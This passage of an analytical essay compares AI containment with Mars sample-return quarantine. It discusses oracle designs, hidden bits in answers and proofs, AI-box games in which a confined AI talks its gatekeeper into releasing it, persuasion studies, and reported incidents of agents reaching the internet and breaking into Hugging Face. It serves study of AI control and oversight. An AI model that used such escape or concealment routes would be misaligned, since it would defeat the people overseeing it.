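In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined one narrow channel, the answers given by an Oracle AI. They defined an Oracle AI as a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They considered physical isolation, limits on what the oracle knows and ways to shape its goals, and found problems with each. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

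Roman Yampolskiy suggested narrowing the channel further in 2012, by allowing only yes-or-no answers. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later described two other designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In the first, the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people have written. In the second, the oracle earns a score only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. A machine waits to see what happens, then scores the answer for accuracy. Since an unread answer cannot influence anyone, the oracle gains nothing by slanting its answers to manipulate a reader.

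The second design could work only for questions whose answers will eventually be known, such as next month's price of copper, which a machine can look up. It also assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score, which is difficult to verify. A modern chatbot resembles an oracle because it answers questions, but it writes long replies in its own words, and an agent with tools is not an oracle.

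### How much an answer can carry

Engineers measure the capacity of a channel in bits. One bit can distinguish two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average around four characters. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits.

| Output | Maximum capacity | Possible outputs |
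|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 2 |
| A choice from eight prepared answers | 3 bits | 8 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits | About 1 million |
| 1,000 tokens | About 16,600 bits | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

Ordinary prose carries much less information than the maximum because readers can guess many of its words. But a reply may also carry information that readers do not notice. If a reply has 100 places where either of two words would work equally well, the choices can hold 100 hidden bits.

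Particles of Martian material below a certain size are unlikely to contain anything alive, because an organism needs room for its machinery. Nobody knows of an equivalent safe number of bits for information, because the effect of a message depends on who receives it and what they do next. A single "yes" could be disastrous if the question is whether to restart a damaged reactor, while a whole encyclopaedia has no effect if nobody reads it. A 1,000-token answer could hold a page and a half of gardening tips or the poliovirus genome, which takes up about 15,000 bits at two bits per letter.

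Limits on outbound data slow the theft of model weights but do little to stop a harmful answer, because it can be short.

Counting bits is still useful because it shows how many possible outputs the operators would have to consider in advance. With a single yes-or-no answer, they can work out what would happen if each answer were wrong, and ask the question only if they could tolerate both outcomes. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which are tedious but possible to check. With 1,000 tokens, nobody can check even a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. The count has to include every answer that contributes to the same decision, since twenty harmless-looking yes-or-no answers can together identify one plan out of a million.

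### What the AI-box games can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky's two role-plays of 2002 tested whether a person talking to a confined AI could be persuaded to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI and, by his account, promised to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they did not release him. Both games had to last at least two hours. He wrote detailed rules only after the second game, but says he had followed the rules for the AI's side in both. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Neither player may reveal what was said without the other's consent.

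Yudkowsky keeps the winning argument secret because he thinks anyone who read it would insist that it would not have worked on them. This is a fair point, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers may have met an argument that would work on a real operator, or they may have decided that losing a game was a good way to draw attention to the danger. If the players reported the results honestly, the games show that a person who is sure of saying no can change their mind within hours, but they provide very little evidence of how often this would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

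Later games have been inconclusive. An online summary, *AI-Box Experiment*, reports five games in total, of which the AI player won three. Even if these were a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* reports a loss. People choose whether to play and whether to write about it, so combining their results would not produce a meaningful success rate.

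The game's rules differ from real containment in ways that could favour either side. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and cannot consult a colleague, whereas a real operator could leave. But the AI player cannot win by handing over a useful-looking design that would let the AI out once somebody built it. This route may be easier in practice, because the operator never has to decide to release the AI.

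*i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, banning some tests and consulting other people about the rest. The AI stayed in its box for two hours and 20 minutes, so the gatekeeper won under the rules. Within the game, however, the AI gained access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from mobile phones, and a real AI with that access would hardly have needed to leave.

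### What persuasion experiments have measured

Controlled experiments now provide better evidence about how far AI can change people's minds, though they concern politics and charity rather than releasing an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

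Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Model size mattered less than many people had feared, since using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

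*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human experts who could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The next table gives each group's effect relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
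|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The result most relevant to isolation came from slowing the AI down and shortening its replies. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. These limits weakened the AI's influence considerably, but it still shifted opinions by almost 10 points.

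The researchers also measured donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Other studies have found smaller effects, partly because they used different scales and methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with a short video of a human advocate for immigration. The chatbots shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points and the advocate by 0.135. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an AI instead of a human, because viewers could not talk back to the video. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that AI moved opinions by less than one point on an 11-point scale in spoken conversations.

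These results don't give a failure rate for gatekeepers. The participants had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the models were persuasive because researchers had told them to be. A trained operator who expects manipulation should do better. But initial opposition was not a reliable defence. Among people who initially disagreed with the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

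Waiting before deciding appears to weaken an AI's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the earlier experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. An operator who reads a short written report and decides a few weeks later is therefore probably harder to sway than one who decides during a live chat. Few companies would accept such a delay for everyday work, but it might be reasonable for an irreversible decision.

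### The undecidability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the computer scientists Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that containment is impossible whatever people do. They based their proof on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program.

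No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. Such a checker could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program. To find out whether a program stops, someone could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program would do harm only if the first stops, so checking the second for harm would show whether the first stops.

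To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They also call a system containable only if its controls stop it whenever it would do harm and otherwise let it act. The second requirement is very demanding. The theorem rules out controls that never make a mistake in either direction, but controls that also block some harmless actions do not need a perfect checker. For example, a developer can always stop a program after an hour without knowing whether it would have finished.

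Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that nobody needs to check every possible program. They noted, for example, that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems work correctly. Developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and write its code in a form that is easier to verify. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can confine a powerful AI, acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

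Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, and that a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. They also accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate as low as people like, though never to zero. This conclusion is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. Planetary protection also allows a small chance of failure.

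In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks always finish their calculation, so in principle one could decide alignment by testing a network on every possible input. This is hopeless in practice, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The researchers suggest instead passing each answer through a "judge" program, which replaces any answer it rejects with a safe one. The filter works perfectly if the judge does. Writing a judge that recognises harmful answers is a more immediate obstacle than Turing's theorem, because for most questions people cannot agree on what it should look for.

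### Answers that anyone can check

People can check the answers to some questions without trusting whoever supplies them. If a machine gives the factors of a large number, for example, anyone can multiply them together to see whether they are right.

The most impressive example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No one could have read it all carefully in a day, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, which the community described in *Lean verification of the Riemann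 Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, since a correct proof of something else would also pass. They also have to trust the checker, though it is a small program that many people have examined. Both tasks are far easier than judging the proof itself.

A correct proof can also carry a hidden message, because the same proof can be written in many ways. A proof of 17 million lines leaves plenty of room for one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed a shorter version, posted on 25 November. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, so it leaves much less room. A very cautious developer could keep the proof inside the container, run the checker there on separate hardware,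 and release only its verdict. That single bit would be enough to tell the world that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But mathematicians would be disappointed, because they read proofs mainly to learn why something is true, and the developer would be withholding the explanation.

Most advice cannot be checked this way. A doctor who asks which treatment is best for a patient cannot define "best" formally, and the correct answer depends on facts about the world that a proof cannot establish. Testing the answer by experiment may take years or put someone at risk. Some questions also depend partly on values, such as how much pain is worth enduring for another month of life. Even with software, engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what they need.

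People are also poor at judging advice by how it sounds. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some useful checks are weaker than a formal proof but more reliable than a reader's impression. Staff can test code in a sandbox, look up a cited source or give the same question to a different model. Each catches some errors, but an answer can pass all of them and still be harmful.

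### Isolation as one layer

According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally believe that nobody can maintain confinement. They may well be right if they mean permanent confinement of a system far more capable than its keepers. Developers usually have a more modest task, such as containing a particular model during a test that lasts hours or weeks. One channel must stay open, but that is a poor reason to leave all the others open.

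How much isolation helps depends on which route is more dangerous. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm through a network connection and an independent 1% chance of causing it through answers that people act on. Cutting the connection reduces the total risk from about 6% to 1%. If the two figures are reversed, cutting the connection reduces the total only from about 6% to 5%. In the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, the models reached outside systems over a network, so the first case looks closer to reality for now. That could change as models become better at persuasion or as people hand more decisions to them.

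Isolation also makes the remaining channel easier to manage. An isolated agent has to send everything through a few known points, whereas one with open internet access can send thousands of messages before anyone looks. Staff can record what passes, limit its length and delay it. The experiment with slower AI replies suggests that such limits do affect influence. Staff can also require a second reviewer for some kinds of output, such as code for critical systems.

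Besides being inconvenient, isolation can lead staff to read a model's answers less carefully because they think the model is safely contained. It can also fail together with the human barrier, since the operator a model persuades may also be able to reconnect the network. A developer can reduce that risk by giving the network controls to someone who never talks to the model.

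## Deciding who may approve a return or a release

The people running a project usually want approval to open its container. In planetary protection, outsiders have had a say in when a container may be opened since the 1960s, but often without the power to refuse.

### The committee that oversaw Apollo

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work in 1966 as the outside check on NASA's lunar quarantine. NASA held six of its eleven seats, as Pugel explains in *Restricted by Whom?* (2017), a NASA historical review. The Public Health Service had two seats and provided the chairman, while the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences had one each. The committee's terms included no voting procedure and limited it to advising, recommending, considering and reviewing, so on paper it could not stop a mission.

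Its power came mainly from laws that its members' departments already enforced. The Public Health Service could quarantine people arriving from abroad, the Department of Agriculture controlled the movement of soil, stone and organisms, and the Department of the Interior oversaw fisheries, which a contaminated splashdown might harm. Health officials had relied on such powers in 1965, when they said the astronauts could not enter the country without special handling.

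In theory, each of these regulators had to approve the release of the lunar samples. In January 1967 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, and the deputy director of NASA's Houston centre, George Low, agreed on a shortcut. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the committee would write the procedures, a single official in Houston would certify that staff had followed them, and the centre's director would then end the quarantine. This spared scientists a long wait, but it gave one person at the centre under inspection the authority of several departments.

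The committee also accepted simpler tests. Its Academy member, the biologist Wolf Vishniac, pointed out that the astronauts might bring home only a few grams of material, too little for the proposed tests. He thought any lunar organisms would reach Earth eventually if exploration continued, so he wanted to look only for infectious ones that posed a clear danger. The committee agreed to test a few sensitive, well-understood species instead of a larger range. The simpler tests still needed 1.2 kilograms of material, 5% of the 24 kilograms expected. The committee also let the crew open the capsule at sea, after deciding that the cabin's filters would remove airborne bacteria on the way home.

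Its release rules were stricter. If a test organism fell ill or something unexplained grew, the regulators would review the case and could keep the samples in the laboratory until every agency was satisfied. But if an astronaut developed an unexplained illness, a NASA medical team would decide on release instead.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagreed. In January 1970 the committee advised NASA to stop quarantining crews. A month later the Academy's space board reviewed the policy and found no reason to end it, according to Pugel. NASA ended the quarantines in May 1971.

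### Presidential approval

The committee was subject to a broader rule on experiments, National Security Action Memorandum 235 (NSAM-235), which President Kennedy issued in April 1963. It covered large experiments that might have significant or lasting effects on the environment, or that might merely provoke allegations of such effects, even if the agency was sure the allegations were false. The head of the agency had to seek the President's approval through the White House science adviser, who could consult the Academy or international scientific bodies. The memorandum remained classified until 1993, so the public could not check whether agencies followed it.

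President Carter replaced it in 1977 with Presidential Directive NSC-25 (PD/NSC-25). As Pugel describes the directive, the agency notifies the White House science office and evaluates the experiment's importance and environmental effects. The science office and the President's environmental council review the evaluation and decide what to do. They may bring in the State Department if other countries could be affected.

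NASA has used this process for spacecraft that carry nuclear material, such as the Cassini probe to Saturn. For those missions, a panel from several agencies writes a safety evaluation. No equivalent panel yet exists for samples. In the talk *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, Clement (2025), an engineer on the Mars programme, described the outside review as still in development. According to slides from NASA's planetary protection office, however, the agency must seek the President's approval for a restricted return.

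NSAM-235 gives the decision to the President, who is outside NASA but may want the mission just as much. A President can overrule NASA, but also appoints its head and may have promised the mission to voters. Kennedy, who issued the directive, also set the deadline that later weakened the Apollo quarantine.

### Three approvals, and then none

COSPAR's policy (2021) required a Mars mission to obtain approval before launch, before leaving Mars and before committing to re-entry. An older NASA rule, *NPD 8020.7G*, also required the agency's planetary protection officer to certify the mission at these points, and again before anyone released the material.

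COSPAR (2024) then rewrote its policy, replacing "requirements" with "guidelines", partly to "limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator". Its introduction said the technical content of the guidelines had not changed, but the new section on restricted returns left out the three approvals, which are still missing from the 2026 version. COSPAR now recommends that missions submit their plans for review before launch and make a reasoned argument to whoever authorises them. It still advises abandoning a sample if containment may have failed and sterilisation is impossible, but does not name anyone who must check.

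The engineers planning NASA's mission had already concluded that the last of the three approvals was impractical. According to Clement, the spacecraft would have approached Earth at about 12 kilometres per second. Controllers would have had four days between aiming it at Earth and releasing the capsule, or 50 hours on a compressed schedule, with one backup opportunity a day and a half later. No committee could hold a formal review in that time, so the engineers proposed to finish all approvals before the spacecraft left Mars orbit.

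| Decision | COSPAR in 2021 | NASA's plan | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch from Earth | Approval | Approval | The mission stays on the ground |
| Departure from Mars | Approval | Final approval | The orbiter waits for another opportunity |
| Re-entry | Approval | Conditions agreed in advance | The samples stay in orbit around the Sun |

Permission to land would have depended on measurements such as the accuracy of the spacecraft's course and the health of its systems. Setting these conditions in advance is better than deciding in a rushed meeting, because experts can set them while little would be lost by refusing. However, the experts might not foresee every fault. If the spacecraft developed one that the conditions did not cover, controllers would have to choose within hours between risking harm to the Earth and losing the samples.

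### A voluntary standard and liable states

No treaty obliges countries to follow COSPAR's policy. In 2017 the United Nations committee on outer space noted COSPAR's long-standing role but did not make its policy a legal requirement, according to *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, a report to the White House science office (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019).

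The Outer Space Treaty itself is binding. Article VI makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise what those companies do there. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the convention, and the Soviet Union paid half.

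An escaped organism would be much harder to fit into this system. Lawyers could dispute whether a leak from a laboratory, years after landing, was damage caused by a space object. The convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own citizens. Compensation is also a poor remedy when nobody can recapture the organism. The prospect of paying it gives governments a reason to be careful, but other countries have no right to stop a mission before it lands.

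### The dispute over NASA's environmental review

American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and invite public comment, but it does not forbid projects with harmful effects. In its 2022 draft impact statement for Mars Sample Return, NASA concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant, because an accidental re-entry was improbable and the samples were unlikely to cause serious harm. NASA described containment as a measure taken out of an abundance of caution.

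One of the most detailed objections came from Robert Walker, a blogger who had been writing a paper on the subject since 2020. Walker complained that NASA planned to rely on biosafety level 4 without mentioning the European Science Foundation's rule that no unsterilised particle above 0.05 micrometres may escape, even though he had pointed NASA to that rule in an earlier round of comments. He noted that even the highest grade of air filter stops only 99.999995% of particles, in tests that go down to 0.12 micrometres.

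The filter figures are less worrying than they look. Manufacturers test these filters at the particle size that is hardest to catch. A 0.05-micrometre particle should be easier to stop than one of 0.12, because air molecules knock smaller particles about and make them hit the filter's fibres more often. The filters are rated to let through one particle in 20 million. If a million particles reached one filter, there would be a 5% chance that at least one escaped, far above the one-in-a-million limit. Two such filters in a row, failing independently, would reduce that chance to about one in 400 million. But Walker is right that biosafety level 4 alone does not establish any such figure, because it describes a laboratory's equipment and working practices. Designers would still have to show that a particular building met the limit.

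His criticism of the draft's references is stronger. NASA had argued that meteorites could carry Martian microbes to Earth faster and with better protection than a spacecraft would. The study it cited was about material travelling from Mars to its moon Phobos, and did not examine whether the blast that throws rocks off Mars would sterilise them. The National Research Council had already warned in 2009 against using meteorites to dismiss the risk.

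Walker also objected that NASA had defined the mission's purpose as returning unsterilised samples, which ruled out sterilisation before anyone had compared the options. He doubted that safety tests could give a clear answer, because each sample tube may contain up to 0.7 nanograms of a given biological molecule from Earth. He estimated that this equals the mass of thousands of very small bacteria made entirely of that molecule.

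The draft included replies to earlier public comments, but according to Walker none of them mentioned the European study. Clement's talk partly answers this from NASA's side, although it is not a reply to Walker. Engineers aimed for a 10⁻⁸ chance of releasing Martian material where they could rely on analysis alone. They planned to test the containers against extreme landings that had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and to use the best available technology where they could not meet a numerical target.

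The talk gives no particle size and covers the mission only up to landing, so it does not answer the question about the laboratory. It also shows that NASA's technical standard differs from the European limit. The standard accepts, but does not require, a release probability below 10⁻⁶ for each phase of a mission. Five phases that each just met that figure would together carry about five times that risk.

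### Return, sterilise or stay on Mars

More than 50 specialists and officials spoke to Locke and colleagues for their report. They agreed more about protecting the Earth than about protecting other planets, but differed over how much caution was sensible. Some would bring nothing back until scientists had shown that a planet was unlikely to have life, or that its life would not harm the Earth. Others wanted samples brought back but thought governments had not prepared laboratories, procedures or a clear approval process.

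The case for returning samples unsterilised is mainly scientific. Laboratories on Earth can repeat measurements, change methods when a result is puzzling and use instruments too large for a spacecraft. A living or recently dead organism would be the most important discovery the samples could yield, and sterilisation would damage the evidence for it.

Walker would sterilise all the rock cores on the way home. He would add samples of dirt, dust and air, collected in sterile containers, and either sterilise those too or study them with remote-controlled instruments in a high orbit. Geologists could still make most of their measurements on sterilised rock. The plan suits Perseverance's cores quite well, because they are unlikely to contain anything alive. Sterilisation would lose more scientific information from samples with a better chance of containing life, which are also the samples that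 most need precautions. Walker says his plan would keep the Earth completely safe, but that depends on the sterilisation working on an unknown organism.

Studying Mars in place would avoid the danger of a return. Locke and colleagues suggest that a temporary ban on restricted returns could encourage engineers to develop better instruments for detecting life there. Walker notes that engineers have already miniaturised an electron microscope and a DNA sequencer for such work, though a sequencer would help only if Martian life used something like DNA. Finding no life at one site would be weak evidence about the rest of Mars, so those who demand proof that Mars is lifeless might never approve a return. A ban would work better if it came with a list of results that would end it.

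### China's schedule and private missions

China has promised to follow COSPAR's policy when it returns samples from Mars around 2031. That promise commits it to less than it would have in 2021, because the policy no longer includes the three approvals. Xinhua, which reported the promise, did not say who could refuse permission to land. But China has a stake in the policy's reputation, and two of its space officials and engineers sit on COSPAR's planetary protection panel. Tianwen-3's scientists plan to drill about two metres down, deeper than Perseverance can, so their samples may need more caution.

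The United States has become somewhat less committed to working with COSPAR. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces an order in which NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told staff to review the agency's rules and recommend changes by December. They are to involve COSPAR "as appropriate" and "without presuming commitments or timelines". The order mainly concerns microbes that spacecraft carry to other planets. In the meantime, it replaces detailed cleanliness rules with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ per mission on the chance of contamination, except for missions that search for life.

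COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option for Mars on 29 September, the day the order appeared online, as Cowing reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (2026). The panel had spent a year consulting, so it was not simply following NASA. COSPAR's leadership still has to approve the change. Neither document relaxes containment of returned samples. But if NASA treats COSPAR's advice as optional, Americans will find it harder to object when another country does the same.

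The gap in authority is larger for private missions. NASA's main planetary protection rule, *NPR 8715.24*, does not bind the public unless a law or contract says so. Locke and colleagues found it unclear whether the officials who license launches could impose such rules on a company. Some company representatives said NASA's policy did not and should not apply to them, and one said compliance could cost up to 40% of its mission's budget. According to SciTechDaily, a later US strategy aimed to create a restricted-return programme and improve coordination with companies, but these goals do not give anyone the power to refuse approval.

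Refusing a return would be even harder with a crew aboard. COSPAR's policy allows controllers to abandon a doubtful sample in space, but no government would leave astronauts there, so the main decision would be whether to let them land on Mars.

### Who can refuse an AI release

AI developers mostly approve their own tests and releases. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, announced in November 2026, was its own decision, and the company can also end it on its own. Outside testers can find problems and advise, but they usually work by invitation.

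METR, an independent evaluator with unusually good access, used internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

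METR's ability to publish an unwelcome conclusion matters, but METR could not make Anthropic slow down. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would be dangerous, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A second reviewer with the same access could check that judgement without making the evidence public.

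On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may be reluctant to risk losing a valuable client.

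European law comes closer to a veto. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training computation. The company does not need permission to release the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, call on companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and fine those that refuse. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

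The United States does not require a federal licence to release an AI model. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, and to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. It can fine companies that break these rules but does not approve models for release.

In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials concentrate on banned content, so a model that is good at breaking into computers could still pass.

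| Outside reviewer | When it acts | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| US President, for a restricted sample return | Before the mission | Yes |
| COSPAR | Before launch, if the mission shares its plan | None |
| METR | When a developer invites it | None |
| European Commission | Usually after release | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public release | Yes, mainly over content |

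### Approving something that keeps changing

Requiring approval only just before public release would have been too late to prevent some of the worst known incidents. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training and later broke into Hugging Face during a test. Waiting until release is like inspecting a Mars sample laboratory only when scientists ask to send samples elsewhere. The first outside approval should therefore come before a developer gives a powerful new model tools or switches off its safeguards for a test. Later approvals could cover wide use within the company and public release.

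A Mars mission involves a few decisions scheduled years ahead, whereas developers can change an AI model, its instructions or its tools in any week. If a company made 50 significant changes a year and each outside review took three weeks, about three reviews would be under way at any time, and some would concern versions the company had already replaced. Reviewers would soon be under pressure to approve changes without examining them closely.

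The conditional approval that engineers planned for the Mars capsule suits AI better. Reviewers could approve a model for certain tools and uses, and agree in advance on which events would suspend that approval, such as an unexplained connection to the internet or a marked jump in ability. Small changes within those limits would need no new review. Someone outside the company would have to see the monitoring data, because the company could otherwise overlook an event that should suspend the approval.

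Stopping is also easier for an AI developer than for a space agency. A capsule near Earth has to land within days or be lost, whereas a developer can switch off a model, investigate for a month and restart it with its weights unchanged. The pause still disrupts customers and sets the company back against its rivals, which can make it hard for a reviewer to refuse approval, especially one who depends on the company for work.
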